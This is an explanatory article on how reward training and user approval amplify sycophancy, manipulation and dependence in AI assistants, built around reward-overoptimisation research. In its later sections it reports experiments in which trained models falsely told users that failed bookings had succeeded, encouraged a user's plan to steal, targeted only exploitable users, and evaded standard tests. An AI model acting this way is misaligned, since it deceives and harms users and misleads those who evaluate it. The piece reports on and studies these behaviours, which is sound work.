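# How optimisation pressure can amplify harmful patterns in AI assistants

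## What does it mean for an AI system to amplify a harmful pattern?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn the patterns of language from vast amounts of text. Companies then train these models further to answer questions, give advice and carry out work, steering them towards results the company can measure, such as a user's approval, a return visit or a finished task. This mostly makes the assistant more useful, but it can also strengthen habits that harm users, because some harmful habits, such as flattery, score well on those measures.

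Suppose a user who has never run a business writes that they will resign on Monday and put all their savings into a café. They have not asked what the rent is. The assistant drafts two replies. The first warns that the rent alone could use up their savings within a year and suggests working out the costs before resigning. The second calls the plan brave and tells the user to trust their instincts. The user reads both and gives the second a thumbs-up.

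One thumbs-up has no effect on an assistant, but a developer can train on the millions that a popular assistant collects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta did this with the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a reply. Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so the team assembled a million examples in which a tenth had hearts, and trained a model to predict the chance that a given reply would earn one. They then trained three versions of the assistant using scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). The versions differed only in the weight given to the heart prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. Helpfulness and safety scores fell,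 and helpfulness fell further under the larger weight. The most visible change in the replies was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Nobody had asked for that tone, but training reinforced it because it earned hearts, and training could reinforce praise for the café in the same way.

Amplification means that optimisation, or repeated interaction between user and assistant, makes a harmful pattern more frequent or stronger. "Pathological amplification" is a descriptive phrase for this, not an established technical term. "Pathological" means only that the pattern harms the user, and is not a diagnosis of anyone.

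An assistant is capability-oriented when its developer tunes it for measured success, and developers measure different things. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports a thirty-day trial of chatbots tuned with a model that predicted, among other things, whether the user would keep talking. These chatbots lost users more slowly than one without such tuning. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do, though it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

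### How developers build an assistant

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Most of its information about the world comes from this stage. They then fine-tune it on example answers written by people or other models, so that it answers questions in a suitable form.

Next they need a way to tell better answers from worse ones at scale. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, people choose between them, and the developers train a separate reward model (some papers call it a preference model) to predict the choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces responses, the reward model gives each one a numerical score, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from changing too much from the version that entered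 this stage. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies rarely run the sequence just once. They keep updating the preference data and the reward models, so ratings from one round can shape the assistant whose responses people rate in the next.

Developers can sometimes use a program to do the judging, for instance by running software tests on code the model has written and rewarding the model for passing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, notes that work on reasoning and on agents often skips preference tuning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that a skewed reward means something different when it comes from a test than when it comes from human preferences. If a software test rewards bad code, somebody specified the test wrongly, but a reward model that favours flattery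 may accurately reflect what the raters preferred.

In practice, a developer combines many rewards. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The post lists rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and explains that their relative weights shape the final behaviour. A finished candidate model goes through automated evaluations and hands-on trials by staff. The company then runs a small A/B test, giving different versions to random groups of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the results look good, the company releases the model.

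User approval can therefore shape a model twice, as a reward in training and as a measure for deciding which version to release. Both uses apply optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards outputs that score well on a chosen measure. Selection can apply considerable pressure even without training on that measure. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant not trained directly for hearts, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the hearts their model predicted and the hearts users gave. They recommend using the prediction, alongside other checks, to decide which models to ship.

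### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something a developer wants but cannot measure directly, such as the user's benefit. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law, named after him, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Meta's use of the heart emoji is an example. Hearts were a reasonable choice for Han and colleagues because they are easy to interpret and new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay: for every ten percentage points more hearts on the first day, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. But when training pushed too hard on hearts, the assistant began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they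 close a conversation, so a farewell was probably an easy way to make a message resemble the end of a good one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classes such over-optimisation as a form of reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in what it stands for.

Approval works as a proxy when a user can judge success on the spot, as with code that runs, but Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it works badly for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. When rating a response, the user cannot know whether the café will fail. Any regret comes months later and never reaches the training data, so training follows the immediate thumbs-up. In their account, commercial pressure adds to the problem, because usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued conversation even where less of it would serve the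 user better. Approval still carries information. In Meta's experiments, hearts and helpfulness tended to go together, but hearts were a poorer guide to safety, no doubt partly because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one.

### Flaw, amplification and growth in use

A flaw that a model already has is different from the amplification of that flaw in training, and both are different from its growth as one person keeps using the system. Discussions of harmful assistants often confuse the three. If a model praises bad plans like the café in one draft out of ten before anyone rewards it for approval, it already has the flaw. If training on ratings raises that to three in ten, training has amplified the flaw. If the user then comes back every evening for more praise and by Friday wants to borrow against the house, the pattern has grown through use, even though the model's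 weights have not changed.

Training can amplify a harmful pattern only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. *What Broke & Why* notes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The reward must also favour the pattern. Shapira and colleagues show that light optimisation pressure increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing responses earn more reward on average than corrections. The pressure magnifies that existing bias.

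In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured a flaw and its amplification separately in OLMo 3, a model that researchers can test after each stage of its training. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and followed each answer with an objection, using eleven wordings of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". After fine-tuning on examples, the model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, a method derived from RLHF that needs less computation and learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. After that stage, the model gave up its correct answer 32% of the time, and the rate stayed about the same through a final stage with automatically checked rewards.

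Oddly, the training pairs contained no examples of caving in. Only 4% had more than one exchange, and a scan found just eleven in which a user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. But in about half the data, the preferred response always came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family, as an easy way to mark quality. The large model happened to cave in 22.5 times as often as the small one, so training the assistant to favour its responses passed the habit on. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the rate of caving in reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, it fell to 0.6%.

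Swapping the labels is not much of a remedy, since it trains an assistant to write like a much weaker model. But it shows that the same procedure can amplify a flaw or almost remove it, depending on which patterns the preference data happens to contain. In Tülu 3, another open model, the official preference training slightly lowered the rate. The OLMo result also shows that amplification does not require users who enjoy flattery, because user approval played no part in labelling those pairs of large- and small-model responses.

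A harmful pattern can grow while a particular person uses a finished model, and a test before and after one training stage will miss that growth. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can compound. A single bad conversation may look innocuous, but someone who acts on a distorted belief can end up in circumstances that reflect the distortion, and those circumstances become the starting point for the next conversation.

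### Two families of harm

Agreement can distort a user's judgement, mainly through sycophancy, which means affirming or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes it as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or would benefit them. Anderson and colleagues separate emotional support from endorsement, so an assistant can sympathise with the user's misery at work without being sycophantic, but it is sycophantic if it approves the café plan without evidence. Researchers define sycophancy differently, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Blank and colleagues count only cases where the assistant abandons a correct answer, Shapira and colleagues count agreement with any false belief that the user has expressed or implied, and others include excessive praise.

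Delegation leads to a different kind of harm, dependence and lost skill. It begins with cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. People did this long before AI, for example by writing shopping lists. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which external reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* found that offloading improved performance but weakened memory.

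Dependence is harder to define. It means relying on an assistant in a way that the user finds hard to control, or that leaves them less able to function without it. Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, look for four signs: using AI to escape personal problems, difficulty cutting down, discomfort without access, and interference with study or work. Other researchers use the word differently. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that some use dependence and addiction as synonyms, some use addiction for the more serious condition, and several don't define their terms. They grouped the studies under compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional attachment. Almost all the studies were surveys, most of them conducted at a single point in time, so the links they found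 between loneliness and compulsive use don't show which came first.

### Why heavy use is not harm in itself

Liu and colleagues stress that frequent use differs from dependence. A programmer who hands code to an assistant eight hours a day may have no trouble stopping and may lose nothing they wanted to keep. A person can also struggle to stop using an assistant whose answers they doubt.

Losing a skill is not always worth worrying about. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see reality accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. They treat deference the same way, since children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to defer, without harm.

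*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidelines for its own model, calls reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve might not endorse relying on the assistant in this way. The test is sensible but hard to apply when the harm is distorted judgement, because months of flattery may also have affected how the person reflects. Usage counts do not resolve this difficulty. OpenAI observes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and daily use looks the same in the logs whether the person found the assistant useful or could not stay away.

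## Why does stronger optimisation magnify a flaw in the reward?

If a reward model scores agreeing with a false belief slightly higher than correcting it, training on those scores makes the assistant agree more often, and stronger training increases the effect. Shapira and colleagues proved this and derived the size of the change. Their result applies to any behaviour detectable in a response, including flattery, needless length and the bubbly tone of Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions. One can predict the change from just the model's responses before training and their scores.

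### How a small gap in reward becomes a large change in behaviour

RLHF usually aims for high scores while keeping the model close to its base policy, the distribution of responses it gave before this stage. A number called β sets the balance. A larger β gives the score more weight relative to the cost of moving away from the base policy, so β measures optimisation pressure. If training finds the best trade-off exactly, the new probability of a response y is

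new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(β × reward of y) ÷ Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response that the base policy never gives has probability zero and stays there. Every other response gains or loses ground according to its score.

In one of the paper's test questions, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat when someone stops exercising and adds, wrongly, that they think it can. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 higher than every correction. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. Odds of 30 to 70 become roughly 49 to 70, so the assistant agrees 41% of the time. At β = 2 the multiplier is 2.7 and agreement reaches 54%. At β = 4 it is 7.4 and agreement reaches 76%, even though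 the reward gap is still 0.5.

| Case | Before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement earns 0.5 more | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
| Correction earns 0.5 more | 30% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Agreement earns 0.5 more but is rare at first | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.73% |

In the second row the gap has the opposite sign, so the same pressure that made the assistant sycophantic makes it more truthful. In the third row the reward favours agreement again, but the model almost never agreed to begin with, so agreement grows sevenfold and still stays below 1%. Enough pressure would eventually overcome this low starting rate, but agreement would reach 30% only at a β of about 12.

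The general theorem replaces the constant gap with a covariance, a number that is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. For any behaviour,

change in the behaviour = covariance of the behaviour with exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

with the covariance taken over the base policy's responses. If a behaviour has no relation to the score, training leaves it where it was.

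For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is the behaviour's rate in the base policy, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among responses that show it, and m₀ is the same average among those that don't. In the muscle example at β = 2, if corrections score 0 and agreeing responses 0.5, then m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.52. The change is 0.21 × 1.72 ÷ 1.52, or 0.24, which takes agreement from 30% to 54% as before. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and almost vanishes near 0 and 1. Moderate training therefore has the most effect where the model wavers, and little where it sticks to what it knows regardless of what the user thinks.

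When optimisation pressure is light, sycophancy rises if the reward tilt is positive and falls if it is negative, regardless of anything else about the reward. The reward tilt is the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of corrections.

### Selecting the best of several drafts

Developers can apply pressure without any training, by drawing N responses from the model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula for this best-of-N method:

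change in the behaviour = N × covariance of the behaviour with U to the power N − 1

where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, responses near the top of the ranking count for more and more.

Because U depends only on rank, a reward gap of 0.05 has the same effect here as a gap of 0.5. In the muscle example, every agreeing response outscores every correction, so the selected response agrees unless all N drafts are corrections. That gives 51% agreement with two drafts, 76% with four and 94% with eight. If corrections outscored agreement instead, choosing the best of four would leave agreement below 1%. Real scores overlap between the two groups, so actual changes are smaller.

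### How raters' bias enters the reward

Reward models are usually trained on raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. A gap of 0.5 therefore means that raters choose the agreeing response about 62% of the time. With this modest preference in the reward, training at β = 4 produces an assistant that agrees with a false claim three times out of four.

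Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction can create the gap. The paper calls these mixed pairs, and measures raters' bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in them. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the reward tilt. If it can't, agreeing responses still get higher rewards on average as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

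Counting which side wins more often can wrongly predict the effect of optimisation. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But light optimisation would reduce agreement, because the fawning response loses so heavily that it pulls the average log-odds slightly below zero.

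Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They have not tested this, but it matters for consumer products, where the person who gives a thumbs-up also wrote the prompt.

Optimisation thus amplifies an existing bias. That bias can come from sources other than raters, such as the pairs of large- and small-model responses in OLMo 3's training data.

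### Does the tilt occur in real reward models?

The theory doesn't establish how often agreement gets a higher reward than correction. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public set of sycophancy tests. In these questions, the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses by instructing a model to support the user's view, and 64 corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

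Agreement received a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts and a lower one on the rest. The share favouring agreement was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar across three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

They next sorted the prompts by tilt and applied best-of-N to a separate model's responses. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative tilt. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the tilt was calculated from one set of responses and correctly predicted the effect of selection on another. On most of the prompts, more optimisation pressure made the assistant less sycophantic.

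An RLHF-trained version of the separate model was nevertheless more sycophantic than its predecessor across the whole set of prompts. This is consistent with the theory because the overall change is an average, so large shifts on a minority of prompts can outweigh small ones on the majority. But the comparison involves only one trained model, so it doesn't show how common that outcome is.

The figure of 30–40% is approximate. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and a reward model that gives higher scores to a confident, encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement. The researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy. One of the three examples that the paper picks at random asks for the assistant's favourite colour and has the user guess blue. Companies often use much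 larger, private reward models, whose bias could be quite different.

### Rare responses with very high scores

The derivation assumes a reward model with unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the ideal trade-off, and actual training has neither. Even under these assumptions, the average gap is a reliable guide only when pressure is light, because the exponential gives more weight to the few highest-scoring responses as pressure increases.

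Shapira and colleagues give an example in which stronger optimisation turns an increase in agreement into a decrease. Every agreeing response earns a reward of 1. Almost every correction earns 0, but a rare few earn much more. Suppose that one correction in a hundred earns 3, and that the base policy agrees 30% of the time. At β = 1 agreement rises to 49%, as expected given that agreement earns more on average. It falls to 39% at β = 2 and below 10% at β = 3, because the policy now mostly produces the corrections that earn 3.

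Conversely, a reward model might favour correction on average but give an extremely high score to some rare piece of flattery, which heavy training would teach the assistant to produce. Average scores could therefore mislead a developer about the effect of heavy training in either direction.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a related result by splitting the reward into a part that tracks what people would accept and a spurious part. Optimisation favours responses with a high total reward, which may not be the ones people would accept. The paper constructs a simple case in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive during training, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses does not guarantee that optimising for its reward will improve them.

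### What the reward leaves out

In the cases so far, the reward favours something harmful. A reward can also do damage by leaving out something that matters. An approval score, for instance, may not measure whether a student can still write an essay without help a year later. If the assistant can win more approval by helping in ways that leave the student less able to write alone, optimisation will tend to favour that kind of help.

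The classic analysis, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), considers a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past a certain point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward covers, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

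This alone need not leave the person worse off, since the gains could exceed the losses. The paper's second theorem gives the conditions under which the losses are certain to win:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less benefit per unit of resource as it grows, with the benefit shrinking towards nothing.
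- At least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm.
- The reward must stay fixed while optimisation continues without limit.

Given these conditions, the person ends up worse off than at the start, whichever incomplete reward they chose and whatever algorithm the robot uses.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but rewards only the first two because they are easier to measure. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. Early optimisation helps. If it evens the values out at 5 each, the reward rises from 2 to 10 and the total value reaches its maximum of 20. But the reward can still increase,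 so further optimisation pushes revenue and engagement towards about 7.1 each and the other two towards zero. This raises the reward to about 14 but lowers the total value from 20 to about 14.

For an assistant, the scarce resource might be the length of a reply or the user's patience. In the café example, each sentence about rent takes up room that could have gone to praise. If warnings displace praise and praise increases approval, replies with warnings will score lower on average. The covariance is then negative, and training removes the warnings even though the reward contains no penalty for them. If a quality missing from the reward does not compete with what the reward measures, this argument gives no reason to expect training to reduce it. If the two tend to occur together, training will probably increase both.

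A reward can also miss effects that appear later. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes proxies that give the right considerations the wrong weights, those that use the wrong considerations to capture a concept, and those that measure over too narrow a domain. A rating at the end of a conversation is too narrow because it misses any later regret. The study also found that, for some proxies, more capable models shifted abruptly to behaviour that scored well but served the true goal badly.

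Later work relies on weaker conditions and reaches a weaker conclusion. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) treat a system as dividing limited effort among several qualities, only some of which an evaluation covers. Their model follows the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards tasks their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's model, the system gives some weight to what its designer wants and some to the evaluation, so qualities outside the evaluation receive less effort than they ideally should.

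This outcome is much milder than collapse. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only the first. If the system puts half its weight on the evaluation and half on the designer's wishes, the unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort when it should get 50%. Total quality is only about 5% below the best possible, and could still be well above its level before training. Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but their result assumes that the evaluation adds weight to measured qualities and that effort on one quality does nothing for another. If checking facts also made users happier, for example, the distortion would be smaller.

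Their second result concerns assistants that use tools. Ten tools form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of ways tools can interact, well or badly, grows much faster than the number of tools. If developers' checks do not grow as quickly, the reward will cover a shrinking share of what matters.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider far more capable systems with a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a reward could stay safe under unlimited optimisation only if it contained an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is too pessimistic for reward models that generalise from examples, though a second theorem partly relaxes the assumption. They also prove a result they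 call Goldilocks' Law, which says that, under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, there is an imperfect reward that improves on the starting point when optimised to a limited degree.

### Reward overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learned from those labels. When the researchers optimised a language model against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured this pattern before anyone had a theory of sycophancy to explain it.

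For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is a measure of how far selection has moved the responses from the original distribution, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone by d = a/b. The team chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. More comparison data and larger reward models improved the results. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

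For stronger optimisation to lower quality, errors must become worse or more common among the highest-scoring responses, as they would if a reward model overrated flattery. Ordinary random error would not have this effect. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still selects for a high true score, only less efficiently. When the true score and the noise vary by equal amounts, each point gained on the proxy brings, on average, half a point of real improvement, however strong the selection.

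An imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, true quality can change direction at most once as optimisation pressure grows. It can therefore improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless flaw. A proxy that overstates every response's quality by the same amount still ranks the responses perfectly, so choosing by it does no damage.

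Researchers disagree about whether a developer can find the peak in advance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can, because people cannot express the true goal mathematically, and therefore recommends limiting optimisation on principle. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the peak, but it needs some responses that already have true scores. It could help where an expert can check the answer, as with the question about muscle and fat. It would be much less useful for the café, where the true score isn't known for a year.

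*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the newest measurements of how much optimisation pressure a given amount of data can support. It repeats the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Under either formula, the distance a model moves from its base policy should increase only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

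According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less each time. The gold-model experiments are a favourable case for adding data, because the model that defines the truth also supplies the labels, so more labels bring the proxy closer to the truth. But human raters who choose agreement over correction 62% of the time will produce a reward gap of 0.5 however many of them a company employs. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data, and sycophancy still rises.

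## What do models learn when they are trained on users' approval?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) reports the founding experiment on this question. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, over repeated rounds on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. Each round of training made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, and the next round used the updated model. The researchers stopped when the ratings levelled off.

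The experiments used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total. In the therapy setting, users described an urge to gamble, drink, steal or lash out, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. One user, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for more cards. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice.

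In the booking setting, the assistant tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event, and the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told users the booking had gone through, carried on as if it had never tried to book, or talked them out of the plan, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

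In the advice setting, users were unsure about doing something risky, such as taking up smoking or skipping their medication. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. In the political setting, users' questions revealed their views. The model often agreed with those views before training, and afterwards it agreed emphatically with even the most extreme ones.

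Apart from the political agreement and some of the risky advice, the original model almost never gave harmful replies, yet they became common within a few rounds. They probably spread so quickly because each round made the rewarded replies a little more common, which gave users more chances to reward them in the next. The same training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to Llama or to very small models.

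The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. Training had rewarded only the model's replies, not any written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But the result suggests that asking a model to explain itself would be a poor way to discover this problem.

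### How training singled out 2% of users

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy setting again with only some of the users exploitable. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user, like the notes kept by an assistant with a memory feature. Exploitable users, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model encouraged their harmful urges and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

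A hypothetical example shows why training can favour encouraging only exploitable users. Suppose these users make up 2% of the total and rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Encouraging everyone gets an average rating of about 2.1, and giving everyone sound advice gets 7.9. Encouraging only the exploitable users and giving everyone else sound advice gets 8.02. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues also implies that training can increase a behaviour with one kind of user and reduce it with another, because the result applies to each prompt separately and a user's profile is part of the prompt.

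The use of extreme ratings probably helped training find the gain in this example, which is only about a tenth of a point. The published algorithm ranks all the conversations together and keeps the top and bottom sixteenths as thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. If exploitable users make up 2% of the population and give sound advice the lowest ratings of all, they can supply almost a third of the thumbs-downs.

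The model could learn to target exploitable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In follow-up tests, half the users were exploitable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage harm among users who liked red but not among those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned to pick out gullible users, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart from the rest of the conversation. It was less accurate, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

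Standard tests detected little of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, and with 2% of users exploitable the differences disappeared. The test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried safeguards during training, which partly helped.

### Were the users built to be exploited?

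Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would reward, so a sceptic could say that the model merely learned what they had put in. They accept that parts of the design are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that turn out well. They reply that they wanted to show that harmful behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how often it does. This reply depends heavily on the 2% result, which means that only a small minority of real users would have to give feedback of this kind. They add that an experiment with real users would be very expensive and, in a setting like therapy, possibly unethical.

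The reply is most convincing for the booking setting. Even users who are not gullible will probably prefer a confirmation to an error message if they cannot see that their hotel booking failed, at least until they find out. The reply is much weaker for the advice setting, where the harm depends on an unrealistic assumption about what happens next.

Two features of the training also made the harmful strategy easier to learn than it would be in a commercial product. The simulated users rated every reply, whereas Meta's users rarely leave a heart. User approval was also the main reward, with no separate score for helpfulness or safety to counterbalance it except when the researchers were testing safeguards. However, the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried to optimise over as many as ten, training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with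 shorter conversations, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulation that takes weeks.

Nobody has published a repeat of this training with real users. The closest successor is *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), which optimises the instructions given to a model, whereas Williams and colleagues changed the model's weights. One of its test environments again simulates a mix of users, some trusting of AI and some sceptical, who ask whether a delusional idea is true.

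El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off with simulated audiences instead of individual users. They trained models to win sales, votes or social media engagement. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. An increase that large can come from a low starting rate, so it does not mean most posts were false.

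### When real people judge the answers

For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. The participants were evaluators hired to find errors, not users looking for advice, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

The study had two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

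The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on visitors' general preferences between chatbots on a public comparison website. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest of the available tests, an approach that imitated how people checked code in a pilot study. The last two columns of the table below show how often evaluators approved a wrong answer.

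| Task and reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

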